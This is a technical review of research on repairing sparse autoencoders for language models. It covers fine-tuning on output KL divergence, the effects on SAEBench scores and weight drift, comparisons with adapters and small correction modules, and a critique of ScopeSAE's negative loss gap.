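| Test | ReLU SAEs after the fine-tune | TopK SAEs after the fine-tune | End-to-end SAEs compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | better | — | — |
| RAVEL | better | worse | worse |
| SCR | worse | better | worse |
| TPP | worse | better | worse |
| Unlearning | — | worse | — |
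| Absorption | — | — | worse |

Scores changed more for the ReLU SAEs than for the TopK SAEs, whose changes were also less consistent. Karvonen calls the ReLU SAEs' gains on sparse probing and RAVEL substantial and their loss on SCR notable. No test score improved for both types, and on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, one type improved while the other got worse.

Some of these differences may be noise. Chanin found that repeating TPP with new random seeds gave a standard deviation of 16 to 39 percent of the score when the test zeroed only a few latents. For SCR the standard deviation was 3 to 6 percent, and the combined RAVEL score varied by at most 0.3 percent. A change in RAVEL is therefore much easier to trust than one of similar size in TPP, and the RAVEL gain for ReLU SAEs is probably the most reliable result in the table. Chanin measured this noise on a single JumpReLU SAE, so the percentages are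 only a rough guide for other SAEs.

Karvonen's main results for SCR and TPP come from zeroing 20 latents. When he tried several numbers and kept the best score for each SAE, the fine-tuned TopK SAEs gained more, especially the wider ones, but the ReLU SAEs still did worse. The larger gains for TopK are not necessarily better evidence, because the best score may come from zeroing many latents, and Chanin found that both tests can favor worse SAEs in that case.

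The two experiments with TopK SAEs also gave conflicting results. The fine-tune improved SCR and TPP in the SAEBench suite, but in the comparison with end-to-end training, scores on the same two tests fell modestly during the final stage. The SAEs differed in training data order and fine-tuning length. Because the results conflict, neither supports a general claim about how the fine-tune affects TopK features.

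The result for end-to-end SAEs is more consistent, since scores fell on four tests while the loss was about the same. Karvonen concludes that these SAEs may have found fundamentally different features that produce a similar KL divergence. This is a reason besides training time to prefer the two-stage method, in which the dictionary learns most of its features by minimizing squared error and the final stage seems too short to replace them. At K = 40 or 80, the losses alone would not have favored either method.

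### Why the features change

Karvonen offers two explanations for the larger changes in ReLU SAEs. ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK SAEs, so they have more room to improve. They also suffer from shrinkage, which training on the model's outputs might partly correct.

The earlier model of a single latent, with true activation a and SAE value h, shows how this could work. Let s be the sensitivity of the predictions to this latent, scaled so that 1 is average. The combined loss is then roughly

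½ (a − h)² + ½ s (a − h)² + λh

which is lowest at

h = a − λ / (1 + s)

With λ = 0.2 and average sensitivity, the shortfall is 0.1, the same as under squared error alone. It falls to 0.02 for a latent with s = 9 and rises to 0.2 for a latent that does not affect the predictions. Fine-tuning should therefore shift shrinkage from latents that matter for the output to those that don't. It cannot eliminate shrinkage, because the penalty still applies.

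This fits the gain on RAVEL, where latents with more accurate values should transfer their information better. The gain in sparse probing is harder to explain this way, because scaling all of a latent's values by the same factor makes little difference to a classifier trained on them. Less shrinkage could help only by restoring weak activations that the penalty had reduced to zero. Shrinkage also doesn't explain the lower scores on SCR and TPP.

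Karvonen did not measure shrinkage before and after the fine-tune, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Two experiments could separate the effect of shrinkage from that of poor reconstruction. One would fine-tune TopK SAEs whose loss gap is as large as the ReLU SAEs'. The other would fine-tune Gated SAEs, which have an L1 penalty but little shrinkage. The suite from Karvonen and colleagues contains Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs at six levels of sparsity, so neither experiment would require training SAEs from scratch.

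Karvonen suspects that TPP and SCR scores are lower after training on KL divergence because the activations aren't shuffled, so each batch is filled with related ones. He tested this by fine-tuning TopK SAEs with 2 and with 32 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, for 25 million tokens each. The two batch sizes gave nearly the same SAEBench scores.

That is evidence against the idea, but it isn't strong. A batch of 32 passages still has only 32 independent contexts, whereas a shuffled batch of the same size could draw its activations from thousands. The larger batches also meant one sixteenth as many updates, which could have offset any benefit from the batch size. The test covered only the short fine-tune, not a full end-to-end run.

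The main comparison gives a better reason to doubt that the lack of shuffling explains the difference. All the SAEs, including the one trained only on squared error, were trained on the same unshuffled passages. If related activations alone had lowered the scores, they should have lowered that SAE's scores too. The lack of shuffling can explain the difference only if it does more harm when the loss includes the KL divergence, which is possible but would need a separate test.

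Karvonen also says that the benchmark, SAEBench, may be misleading. It rewards latents that separate concepts people can name, but a language model may use features that mix these concepts. In that case, an SAE could score lower because it describes the model more faithfully.

Existing evidence offers little support for this. Braun and colleagues' KL-only SAEs learned different features with each random seed, and Lee and Heimersheim found that those features affected GPT-2's predictions less than standard SAE features did. But Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs also minimized squared error, which may make them more stable, and he did not compare seeds. RAVEL is also a partial counterexample, because it intervenes in the model and measures the resulting answers. A latent that matches a feature the model uses should do fairly well on RAVEL, unless the model mixes together attributes such as a city's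 country and its language.

A test on circuits would be more informative than more SAEBench scores, which cannot settle the objection because it concerns what the benchmark rewards. Karvonen expects circuit analysis to benefit most from the repair, because researchers who trace a prediction through SAE latents often find that the reconstruction error is among its most important causes. If the fine-tune moves the error into directions with less influence, the latents should account for more of the prediction. He did not test this. Even if the result were positive, researchers would need to check that the latents in the new circuit have the same effects in the original model, since the fine-tune could also make latents that used to represent something else carry the missing information.

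### How far the weights move

If the latents kept their meaning, descriptions of them written before fine-tuning would still apply. As a first check, Karvonen measured the cosine similarity between each latent's weights before and after fine-tuning, separately for the encoder and the decoder. He did this for ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

In three of the four SAEs, the decoder changed more than the encoder, but in the narrower ReLU SAE, the encoder changed more. Karvonen calls this unexpected and suggests that width may affect how the weights adapt. With only one SAE for each combination of architecture and width, an effect of width is hard to distinguish from a peculiarity of the narrower ReLU SAE.

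The pattern in the other three is reassuring for feature faithfulness, because changing a latent's decoder column doesn't affect when it fires. But similar encoder weights don't guarantee similar codes, because a TopK SAE keeps only the K latents with the largest inputs. Suppose K is 80 and the latents ranked 80th and 81st receive inputs of 0.52 and 0.50. If fine-tuning raises the second input by 5 percent, to 0.525, that latent fires instead of the other, although the weights have hardly changed. Such changes mostly affect weak activations, but there may be several on every token.

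As with adapters, a researcher could measure this directly by counting how often the same latents fire before and after the repair. They could also check whether the old descriptions of a sample of latents still predict the new activations.

The similarities also need a baseline, because some of the movement could come from further training of any kind rather than from the model's outputs. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous research release, addresses the same problem in studies that retrain an SAE at successive stages of a language model's fine-tuning. It retrains the SAE with the same recipe on the unchanged model and finds movement, which must come from the retraining itself. The equivalent control for Karvonen's repair would be to train for another 15 million tokens on squared error alone. Only movement beyond what that training produces would be an effect of the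 KL divergence.

### Use in released suites

Most researchers download SAEs rather than train them, so the repair matters most if the published suites include it. Google adopted it for part of Gemma Scope 2, the suite for its Gemma 3 models that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues first trained JumpReLU SAEs on squared error and then fine-tuned "a select few" with the method of Braun and colleagues as refined by Karvonen. Their loss adds an adjustable weight β:

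(MSE + α β KL) / (1 + β)

With β = 1 this is Karvonen's loss, and with β = 0 it is ordinary squared-error training. In the earlier example, β = 3 gives (2.0 + 3 × 200 × 0.01) / 4 = 2.0. The total is unchanged, but the KL divergence now has three quarters of the weight. A given β therefore gives the KL divergence the same relative weight at every layer, width and sparsity. McDougall and colleagues say the formula also applies to transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP block's output from its input.

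Their paper does not identify the fine-tuned SAEs or give the value of β or the number of tokens. It reports loss gaps and interpretability scores for the suite but does not compare SAEs before and after this stage. The printed formula has no sparsity penalty, but the stage presumably kept one, because JumpReLU SAEs need it to keep L0 from rising. The adoption shows that experienced SAE developers considered the method worth using, but the paper adds no evidence of how well it works, including on JumpReLU SAEs, which Karvonen did not test.

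A user may also find it hard to tell which SAEs were fine-tuned this way. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one of the models, sorts its SAEs by location, width and L0 but does not mark any as fine-tuned end-to-end. "Fine-tuned" also has another meaning in this suite. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base models' SAEs on conversations. This adapts an SAE to a different language model and does not in itself involve the KL divergence.

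Alibaba's suite for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models followed in 2026. It has 14 groups of TopK SAEs for seven models, with K = 50 or 100 and one SAE for every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes training on reconstruction, with an auxiliary loss to reduce the number of latents that never fire and a filter to remove activations with extreme norms. It mentions no training stage that uses the model's outputs. According to Alibaba Cloud, the training used 500 million tokens, the same number as in Karvonen's main comparison. The values of K are also within the range where 25 million tokens of fine-tuning worked well on Gemma-2-2B, so users could try the repair on these SAEs.

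Repairing a whole suite takes far more compute than repairing one SAE. The Qwen3-8B suite has 72 SAEs, one for each of 36 layers at each of two values of K. A single run of the model over 500 million tokens could supply activations for all of them, but the final stage would need separate passes for each SAE. Those passes would be equivalent to running the model over 72 × 25 million × 4 = 7.2 billion tokens, about 14 times as many as in the shared run. The compute required may be one reason McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned only a few SAEs, though they do not explain their choice.

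## Comparing the repairs and applying them together

Fine-tuning the dictionary and adapting the language model close similar shares of the loss gap, but researchers measured most of those shares on different SAEs. Karvonen compared the two repairs on the same SAE and found that fine-tuning the dictionary worked slightly better. He also tried several much smaller corrections, which gave more than half the gain of fine-tuning but added almost nothing to an SAE he had already fine-tuned. He infers that ordinary training leaves a common error that is easy to correct. His results fit this explanation, but several unrelated errors could produce much the same pattern.

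### The comparison on one SAE

Karvonen used a TopK SAE from the SAEBench suite, with K = 80 and about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He trained every repair on the Pile, the same text collection the SAE was trained on. The fine-tune and the adapters each trained on 25 million tokens, with a learning rate that fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. He placed the rank-16 adapters in all layers of the language model in one run and only in the layers after the SAE in another.

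The dictionary fine-tune reached a slightly lower loss than adapters placed in all layers, and took slightly less time. Adapters placed only after the SAE did much worse than the fine-tune.

Fine-tuning's narrow lead over adapters in all layers could easily depend on the settings. Chen and colleagues used rank 64 in their timing runs and found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss. Fine-tuning also trained far more parameters, since the SAE's encoder and decoder hold about 300 million weights, while rank-16 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B would hold about 21 million. Adapters may also need a different learning rate from full weight matrices, and Karvonen does not report tuning it separately.

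The comparison used a single SAE, so it cannot show whether the order depends on sparsity. It might, because Karvonen's fine-tune had not converged at K = 20, whereas Chen and colleagues' adapters closed the largest share of the gap for the sparsest SAEs.

Adapters after the SAE probably do poorly for a more basic reason: they leave the code unchanged. They can only make better use of what the active latents already carry, whereas the two stronger repairs can both change which latents fire. Karvonen did not test this explanation. Fine-tuning only the decoder, as in *ScopeSAE*, also keeps the code fixed, so comparing it with a full fine-tune of the same SAE would show how much of the gain depends on changing the code.

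### Smaller corrections

Karvonen also froze both the SAE and the language model and trained a small module between them. One version was a low-rank linear map with a skip connection, which passes the reconstruction through unchanged and adds a correction to it:

y = x̂ + UVx̂

Here U has d rows and r columns, V has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than the activation width d. The other version was a small MLP with a skip connection:

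y = x̂ + W₂ ReLU(W₁x̂ + b₁) + b₂

V, W₂ and b₂ start at zero, so neither module has any effect before training. After training, each module reduced the loss about 60 percent as much as fine-tuning the SAE did.

The linear module is equivalent to a restricted change of the decoder. Since x̂ = Dz + c,

y = (I + UV)(Dz + c) = D′z + c′

with D′ = (I + UV)D and c′ = (I + UV)c. A researcher can therefore train the module and then fold it into the SAE. Each latent still adds a single fixed direction to the reconstruction, and the repaired SAE needs no extra computation. The MLP cannot be folded in, and with it the contribution of a latent depends on which other latents are active. As the two modules gained about the same, the linear one is the better choice for interpretability.

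In another experiment, Karvonen added low-rank adapters to the SAE's own weights. Full fine-tuning was consistently better than adapters of rank 2 or rank 64, but rank-2 adapters achieved more than half of full fine-tuning's gain. For a 65,536 by 2304 matrix, a rank-2 adapter has about 136,000 trainable parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the matrix.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in the language model. They trained adapters in one layer at a time after a Gemma Scope SAE. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88 percent of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers, and the gain shrank as the adapted layer moved further away. This makes sense because the next layer can respond to an error before other layers have processed it. Its attention and MLP blocks also add their outputs to the residual stream, so adapters there can correct the reconstruction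 much as Karvonen's MLP module does. Unlike that module, they can also use information from other tokens through attention.

The 88 percent and the 60 percent have different baselines. If adapters in all the later layers achieved two thirds of the fine-tune's gain, adapters in the next layer alone would achieve 0.88 × 0.67, or about 59 percent, of that gain. The two thirds is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the next-layer result isn't necessarily better than the result from Karvonen's modules.

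| Repair | Can it change which latents fire? | Gain compared with fine-tuning the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapters in all layers | yes | slightly smaller |
| Rank-16 adapters after the SAE | no | much smaller |
| Low-rank linear map after the SAE | no | about 60% |
| Small MLP after the SAE | no | about 60% |
| Rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights | yes, if it changes the encoder | more than half |

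### Whether the repairs correct the same error

To see whether the gains add up, Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then trained the linear map or the MLP on its output. Neither reduced the loss much further. He takes this result, the success of the rank-2 adapter, and the short training that the fine-tune needs as evidence for a common error.

The result for the linear map is weak evidence, because fine-tuning the SAE can already make every change that the map can. Once fine-tuning has produced a good decoder, the map can add little improvement, however many separate errors there were at the start. The MLP result is slightly stronger evidence, because the MLP can make corrections that no change to the decoder could reproduce. Apparently, few of those corrections would have helped.

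Suppose an SAE has a loss gap of 0.10 nats, and two unrelated errors account for 0.02 nats each. Fine-tuning corrects both errors and reduces the gap to 0.06 nats. A small module that corrects only one of them achieves half of fine-tuning's gain and adds nothing when applied after fine-tuning. A second module that corrects only the other error gives the same results. Each module's gain therefore overlaps with fine-tuning's, but the two modules' gains don't overlap with each other.

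Combining two small repairs on an SAE that has not been fine-tuned would be more informative. If each repair alone achieves 60 percent of the full gain from fine-tuning, and the two together cannot exceed the full gain, then at least 20 percentage points must overlap. The other 40 points of each could still come from fixing different errors. A combined gain close to 60 percent would suggest that the repairs fix the same error, while one close to 100 percent would suggest that they fix separate errors.

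Karvonen also reports in the main text that combining the methods brought little further improvement when the combination included adapters in the language model. However, the detailed results cover only the modules added after fine-tuning. Adapters around a fine-tuned SAE would be a stricter test because, unlike the SAE, they can use other tokens and change several layers.

The rank-2 result is better evidence that much of the correction is simple. But full fine-tuning did better than rank 64, and Chen and colleagues' adapters kept improving at higher ranks, so part of the gain seems to need many small changes.

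### Possible causes

Shrinkage, the most familiar systematic error in SAEs, cannot explain these gains. Karvonen's comparison used a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues found no consistent underestimation in such SAEs. The rank-2 result is also evidence against uniform shrinkage. Making every reconstruction 5 percent longer requires changes in all 2304 dimensions, but a rank-2 change to the decoder can move reconstructions along only two directions.

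A constant offset, where every reconstruction misses the activation by the same vector, would be an equally simple error. But ordinary training already corrects this, because the squared error is lowest when c makes the average error zero. Retraining c in addition to the scale factors added almost nothing to Wright and Sharkey's early repair, though they also trained on squared error.

A different offset might still improve the predictions, for example by pushing a neuron in the next layer over its threshold more often. The linear map has no offset, but it could produce one from the large constant part of the reconstruction. To test whether an offset helps, a researcher could freeze everything except c and train c on the KL divergence. Since c has only 2304 entries, a large gain would show that changing the offset improves the predictions.

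Errors in directions to which the outputs are sensitive are a more promising explanation, but a simple version of it fails too. For a small error e, the KL divergence is about ½ eᵀFe, where F gives the sensitivity in each direction. Suppose that F were the same for every token. Training on squared error makes e uncorrelated with every latent, because otherwise a change to the decoder could reduce the error further. If a repair then adds a linear correction Mz to the reconstruction, the average divergence changes by

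½ E[(Mz)ᵀF(Mz)]

The term that combines e with Mz averages to zero, and what remains is never negative. No linear or constant correction would therefore reduce the divergence, even if F gave nearly all its weight to two directions. Yet Karvonen's linear map achieved 60 percent of the fine-tune's gain.

The map can help if sensitivity varies between tokens. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 on two equally common kinds of token, but the true activation along its direction is 1 on the first kind and 2 on the second. The decoder with the lowest squared error reconstructs 1.5 on both. If the predictions are nine times as sensitive on the first kind, reconstructing 1.1 instead raises the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.41 but lowers the average divergence from 0.625 to 0.225.

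Two other explanations are possible. The errors may be too large for the quadratic formula, as with the neuron that has a threshold, or the decoder may not have reached its lowest squared error in ordinary training. A control that trains the same linear map on squared error would test for incomplete training. If this training also lowered the spliced-in loss, part of the supposed output error would be ordinary reconstruction error.

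A repair that changes the encoder can also make the SAE select latents that carry information in the sensitive directions, which would lower the divergence even if F never varied. This may be why the repairs that can change the code did best.

A repair could reduce errors in sensitive directions, because training on squared error does not seem to keep errors out of them. Lee and Heimersheim found this at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, but their results were less consistent at other layers.

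### Measuring the corrections directly

The corrections themselves would provide better evidence than the losses. A researcher could apply each repair to the same SAE and record, for each token,

δ = x̂(after) − x̂(before)

The average of δ is the constant part of the correction. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, would show how many directions it takes to describe the rest. The researcher could then add only the constant part, or only the part along the first few directions, to the old reconstruction and measure how much of the gain remains.

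If two repairs correct the same error, their values of δ should also be similar token by token. Adapters after the SAE don't change x̂, so comparing them would require using the activations after the next layer. Neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues made this comparison, and no later study appears to have made it.

The closest later test is in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which studied the direction in which a model's activations vary most. In the middle layers of most of the models tested, a few tokens have extremely large values along this direction. This direction accounts for about 78 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 99.9 percent in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B.

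Delisle and Tan removed this component from the activations, trained new TopK SAEs on what was left, and added the exact component back to each reconstruction. They compared these SAEs with standard ones at K = 64. The table gives the loss gaps for four of the nine models.

| Model | Standard SAE (nats) | SAE trained without the component (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
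| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |

Removing the component along this direction helps mainly by freeing latents to represent something else. Standard SAEs already reconstruct the component almost perfectly, but they use many latents to do so. On tokens with very large activations, the standard SAE for Qwen used about 63 of its 64 active latents on features at least slightly aligned with the direction. Even on ordinary tokens it used 27, compared with about three in GPT-2.

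For Gemma-2-2B, this direction is unlikely to be the common error. Removing it closed less than 5 percent of the gap, whereas Karvonen's fine-tune closed 20 to 50 percent at a neighboring layer of the same model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this direction could account for a gain as large as those from the other repairs, so the main error may differ between models.

The experiment is a limited test of Karvonen's hypothesis. Delisle and Tan trained new SAEs instead of repairing old ones, and they chose the direction for its variance rather than for its effect on the predictions. Their SAEs were also small, with four times as many latents as activation dimensions, and were trained on only five million different activations. The loss gaps come from one SAE of each kind per model. Fine-tuning both kinds on the model's outputs would show whether the two gains overlap. If fine-tuning helped the new Qwen SAE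 much less than the standard one, the two methods would be correcting some of the same error.

### What remains after the repairs

Karvonen's fine-tune leaves 50 to 80 percent of the original gap, and his small modules hardly reduce it further. The remaining gap could come from too little training, from a dictionary that lacks some features, or from the limit on how many latents can be active at once.

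Incomplete training explains some of it, since neither Chen and colleagues' adapters nor Karvonen's fine-tune at K = 20 had converged. Training the SAE for longer in the ordinary way also helps. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Gemma-2-2B, the cross-entropy loss with adapters was 2.57 nats after 12 hours of training and 2.55 nats after 107 hours.

More training on the outputs alone seems less promising at moderate sparsity. At K = 40, 80 and 160, Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs were trained this way on 20 times as many tokens as his fine-tuned SAEs, but their loss was no lower. Very long runs may still help, since the end-to-end SAE for Llama-3.2-1B eventually overtook the adapted model.

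A larger dictionary can represent more features, which lowers both the squared error and the loss. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents at a fixed L0, the loss gap and the KL divergence both followed a power law in the squared error. Delisle and Tan's tests of small SAEs on GPT-2 allow a rough comparison of width and sparsity. Doubling the number of latents cut the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction by 12 percent, and doubling K from 64 to 128 cut it by 24 percent. Both width and sparsity therefore limited these SAEs, but the figures describe reconstruction before any repair, so they do not directly show how much of the remaining loss gap is due to each.

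Some of the error may persist however wide the dictionary becomes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and did not do so mainly by reversing shrinkage. It predicted the error better for narrow and sparse SAEs, which suggests that they miss features in large linear subspaces of the activation space.

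In the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, but fell when more latents could be active. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than the one trained on the predictable part. They infer that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a wider SAE could still learn. Both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

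Karvonen's linear map cannot use most of this predictability because its input is the reconstruction, not the original activation. Giving it the original activation would lower the loss, but would also let information reach the later layers without passing through any latent. Fine-tuning the encoder can recover some of the missing information, but the encoder must still represent it with the same limited number of latents.

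Applying Engels and colleagues' method to an SAE before and after fine-tuning would help explain the remaining gap. If the remaining loss came mostly from the predictable part, a wider dictionary would be the natural next step. If it came mostly from the other part, allowing more active latents would probably help more than adding new ones.

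## Fine-tuning only the decoder, and reconstructions that beat the original loss

A more cautious way to fine-tune an SAE is to freeze its encoder and train only the decoder on the model's outputs. Zeng, Fu and colleagues did this in *ScopeSAE*, not to repair their SAE but to find out why its reconstructions gave a loss 0.20 nats lower than the model's own activations. Fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.27 nats but brought the predictions much closer to the original model's, which is an improvement for anyone trying to explain that model.

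### What a frozen encoder guarantees

Freezing the encoder, as in Wright and Sharkey's early repair, keeps each token's code the same, so fine-tuning can change only the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. Zeng and colleagues also rescaled these directions to length 1 every ten steps, so training could turn them but not change their length much.

They also froze the encoder's offsets. Some TopK SAEs subtract an offset from the activation before encoding and add the same offset back after decoding, so training it to help the decoder would also change the code.

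Fine-tuning only the decoder leaves the latent activations unchanged, so L0, sparse probing scores and descriptions of when a latent fires all stay valid, as they do with adapters placed after the SAE. They may no longer hold after fine-tuning all the weights, as Karvonen does.

Steering, RAVEL and circuit analysis also depend on what a latent adds to the reconstruction, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of San Francisco, many of which come from travel guides. Training on the outputs may add a component for travel writing to the latent's direction, because this improves next-token prediction. The description "fires on San Francisco" would still be correct, but strengthening the latent would also make the text sound more like a travel guide.

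Even with the code held fixed, a lower loss after decoder training is also weak evidence that the latents match the model's features, because a decoder seems able to adapt fairly well even to an arbitrary code. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) gave SAEs for Gemma-2-2B a random encoder, froze it, and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds. With about 160 active latents, the reconstructions still explained 60 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. On RAVEL, a frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.63, while its fully trained counterpart scored a little over 0.7.

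The frozen encoder also limits the repair, because the decoder cannot restore information that the code lacks. Still, Karvonen's low-rank map can be folded into the decoder, so decoder-only training should achieve at least as much, provided that it can also change the lengths of the decoder's directions. The experiment in *ScopeSAE* can't confirm this, because it began with a negative gap.

### An SAE that chooses a layer for each token

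An ordinary SAE reads the same layer on every token. ScopeSAE picks a layer for each token according to how much that layer seems to matter for the prediction. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat version of a small Meta model with 16 layers, and allowed the method to choose among layers 3 to 11. It runs the model forward and backward and gives each layer the score

s = g · h

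Here h is the token's activation at that layer, and g is the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to h. The score estimates how far this log-probability would fall if h were set to zero. Zeng and colleagues normalize the scores across layers and select the layer with the highest score. The normalization doesn't change which layer they select, because subtracting the same mean from every score and dividing by the same standard deviation preserves the ranking.

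A single TopK SAE with 16,384 latents learns to reconstruct the selected activations, using about 100 million tokens of web text. During evaluation, each reconstruction replaces the activation only at the layer selected for that token.

At K = 64, the spliced model's loss was 0.20 nats below the original's, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 22 percent higher. A standard TopK SAE at layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10 nats, as standard SAEs usually do. In Delisle and Tan's tests, standard SAEs raised the loss on all nine models, by 0.08 to 0.24 nats.

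Zeng and colleagues found negative gaps on three more chat models, from −0.12 nats on Llama-3.1-8B to −1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The Qwen improvement seems too large to come from a gain in knowledge about text. Delisle and Tan found that Pythia-6.9B, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, has a loss only 0.99 nats lower.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the SAE improves predictions by removing material unrelated to the prediction. They split the SAE's error into a part parallel to the gradient g and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction. The parallel part lowered the loss from 3.778 to 3.667 nats, while the perpendicular part raised it to 4.108.

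The part perpendicular to the gradient raised the loss by 0.33 nats, so calling it "unrelated" is too strong. A very small perpendicular step leaves the log-probability of that token's target unchanged. The increase must therefore come from steps too large for the gradient to describe, or from later tokens, whose predictions depend on the altered activation through attention. The experiment shows that the effect comes from the perpendicular part but does not explain why removing that part should help.

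### The fine-tuning control

To find out whether the choice of layers was responsible, Zeng and colleagues took the finished SAE, froze its encoder, and trained the decoder on about 20 million more tokens with the loss

MSE + 0.1 × KL(P‖Q)

where P is the original model's distribution and Q is the spliced model's. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak rate in the first stage. The loss gap went from −0.20 to +0.07 nats, and the fraction of loss recovered fell from 1.03 to 0.99. The reported KL divergence fell from 495 to 98.

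These divergences are probably in nats per 512-token passage, because the code that Zeng and colleagues describe divides the total by the number of passages. They can't be in nats per token, because a model that far from the original would have an enormous loss. Dividing by 512 gives about 0.97 nats per token before the fine-tune and 0.19 after it.

This scale also means that the decoder in effect trained almost entirely on KL divergence, even with a weight of 0.1 on the KL term. At the start, that term contributes about 50 to the training loss, while the squared error, which Zeng and colleagues divide by the activation's squared length, contributes about 0.24. Karvonen's method avoids such an imbalance by rescaling the KL term in every batch.

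Zeng and colleagues infer that the decoder's directions are responsible for the effect, and that only training on prediction-relevant layers could have produced these directions. The first inference is reasonable, since nothing else changed. They also write that the fine-tune preserved the feature dictionary, but it changed the dictionary, whose directions are the decoder's columns, and preserved the code.

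The second inference does not follow. KL training pulls the spliced model towards the original, whose loss gap is zero by definition, so if it succeeds, it will remove a negative gap whatever its cause, even a flaw in the evaluation. Zeng and colleagues add that a standard SAE's loss has no term favoring directions that matter for the prediction. This is also true of their own SAE, which minimizes squared error too and differs only in the activations it trains on.

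ScopeSAE was also the only SAE to receive the fine-tune. Without the same treatment for the standard TopK SAE, the experiment can't show how much of an ordinary, positive gap decoder training would close. The usual formula gives nonsense for the SAE that did receive it:

(−0.20 − 0.07) / −0.20 = 1.35

By this measure, a fine-tune that made the loss worse closed 135 percent of the gap.

### Whether the choice of layer gives away the answer

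The method selects each layer using the true next token, which the model is supposed to predict. The activation comes from an ordinary forward pass, so it contains no information about that token beyond what the preceding text implies, but the choice of layer may add some. A choice among nine layers can carry up to ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of information per token, far more than the 0.20 nats to be explained.

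Suppose the original model gives "river" and "lake" a probability of 0.5 each. Replacing the activation at layer 4 with its reconstruction changes this to 0.6 and 0.4, and replacing it at layer 9 changes it to 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that uses the correct answer can always pick the helpful layer, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51 nats, a gap of −0.18. A rule that picks at random between the same two reconstructions has an average gap of +0.02.

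Zeng and colleagues tested this objection by repeating the whole procedure with the model's own most probable token as the target. They retrained the SAE on the activations selected this way and ran each version with three random seeds. The average gap was −0.206 nats with the predicted token and −0.197 with the true one, a difference within the spread between seeds. As described, the predicted-token version never uses the true token to select a layer, so a leaked answer can't explain its lower loss. They report this control only for Llama-3.2-1B, so the objection could still apply to the much larger gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

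The layer choice may still carry information about the model's final guess back to an early layer. The method runs the model to the end to find its most probable token, then uses that token to decide which earlier activation to replace, which can strengthen the original guess. With predicted-token selection, the loss fell by 0.469 nats on tokens that the original model had guessed correctly and rose by 0.167 nats on the others. Greater confidence in the same guesses would produce this pattern, and Zeng and colleagues also describe the effect as sharpening predictions that the model already supports.

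In another control, they trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer and used the ScopeSAE rule to choose among them. The gap was +0.081 nats. The gaps of the separate SAEs average about 0.098 nats when weighted by how often the rule picks each layer, so choosing a layer for each token reduced the gap by perhaps 0.02 nats. Choosing the layer is not enough by itself.

The choice of layer for each token could still matter more for the shared SAE, because its squared error is nearly twice that of the standard TopK SAE at layer 11, and larger errors give a well-informed choice more room to lower the loss. A simple test would be to keep the shared SAE and shuffle the layer choices among tokens. If the loss stayed below the original loss, the dictionary would be responsible. If it rose, the effect would depend on matching each token with its layer.

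### Lower loss, different predictions

If the text followed the original model's distribution P, and Q had no advance information about the next token, the average loss gap would equal KL(P‖Q), which is never negative. A real negative gap therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails. The predicted-token control removes the advance information, so the remaining explanation is that the original model fits the text poorly. This is plausible for chat models, since their later training moves them away from plain web text. All four models in *ScopeSAE* are chat versions. Running the same experiment on base models would show whether the effect depends on chat training.

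The published figures suggest that the original model fits the text very poorly. The loss of 3.778 nats with the SAE implies a loss of about 3.98 without it, and the results for correctly and incorrectly guessed tokens imply that the original model's top guess was right about 59 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same text, its wrong guesses had an average loss of more than 8 nats, even if the correct ones averaged as much as 1. Simple recalibration could improve such a model. Dividing its output scores by a single constant, fitted on other text, would show how much of the SAE's 0.20-nat improvement comes from a better level of confidence alone.

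These SAEs rank very differently by loss gap than by KL divergence. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the published divergences are totals over 512 tokens. RouteSAE is an earlier method that learns which layer to read. The "stabilized" version of ScopeSAE uses averages from earlier batches to choose among each token's three highest-scoring layers.

| SAE, all with K = 64 | Loss gap (nats) | Published KL | KL per token (nats) |
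|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.97 |
| ScopeSAE, stabilized layer choice | −0.005 | 523 | 1.02 |
| ScopeSAE after decoder fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 | 0.19 |
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 | 0.21 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.16 |

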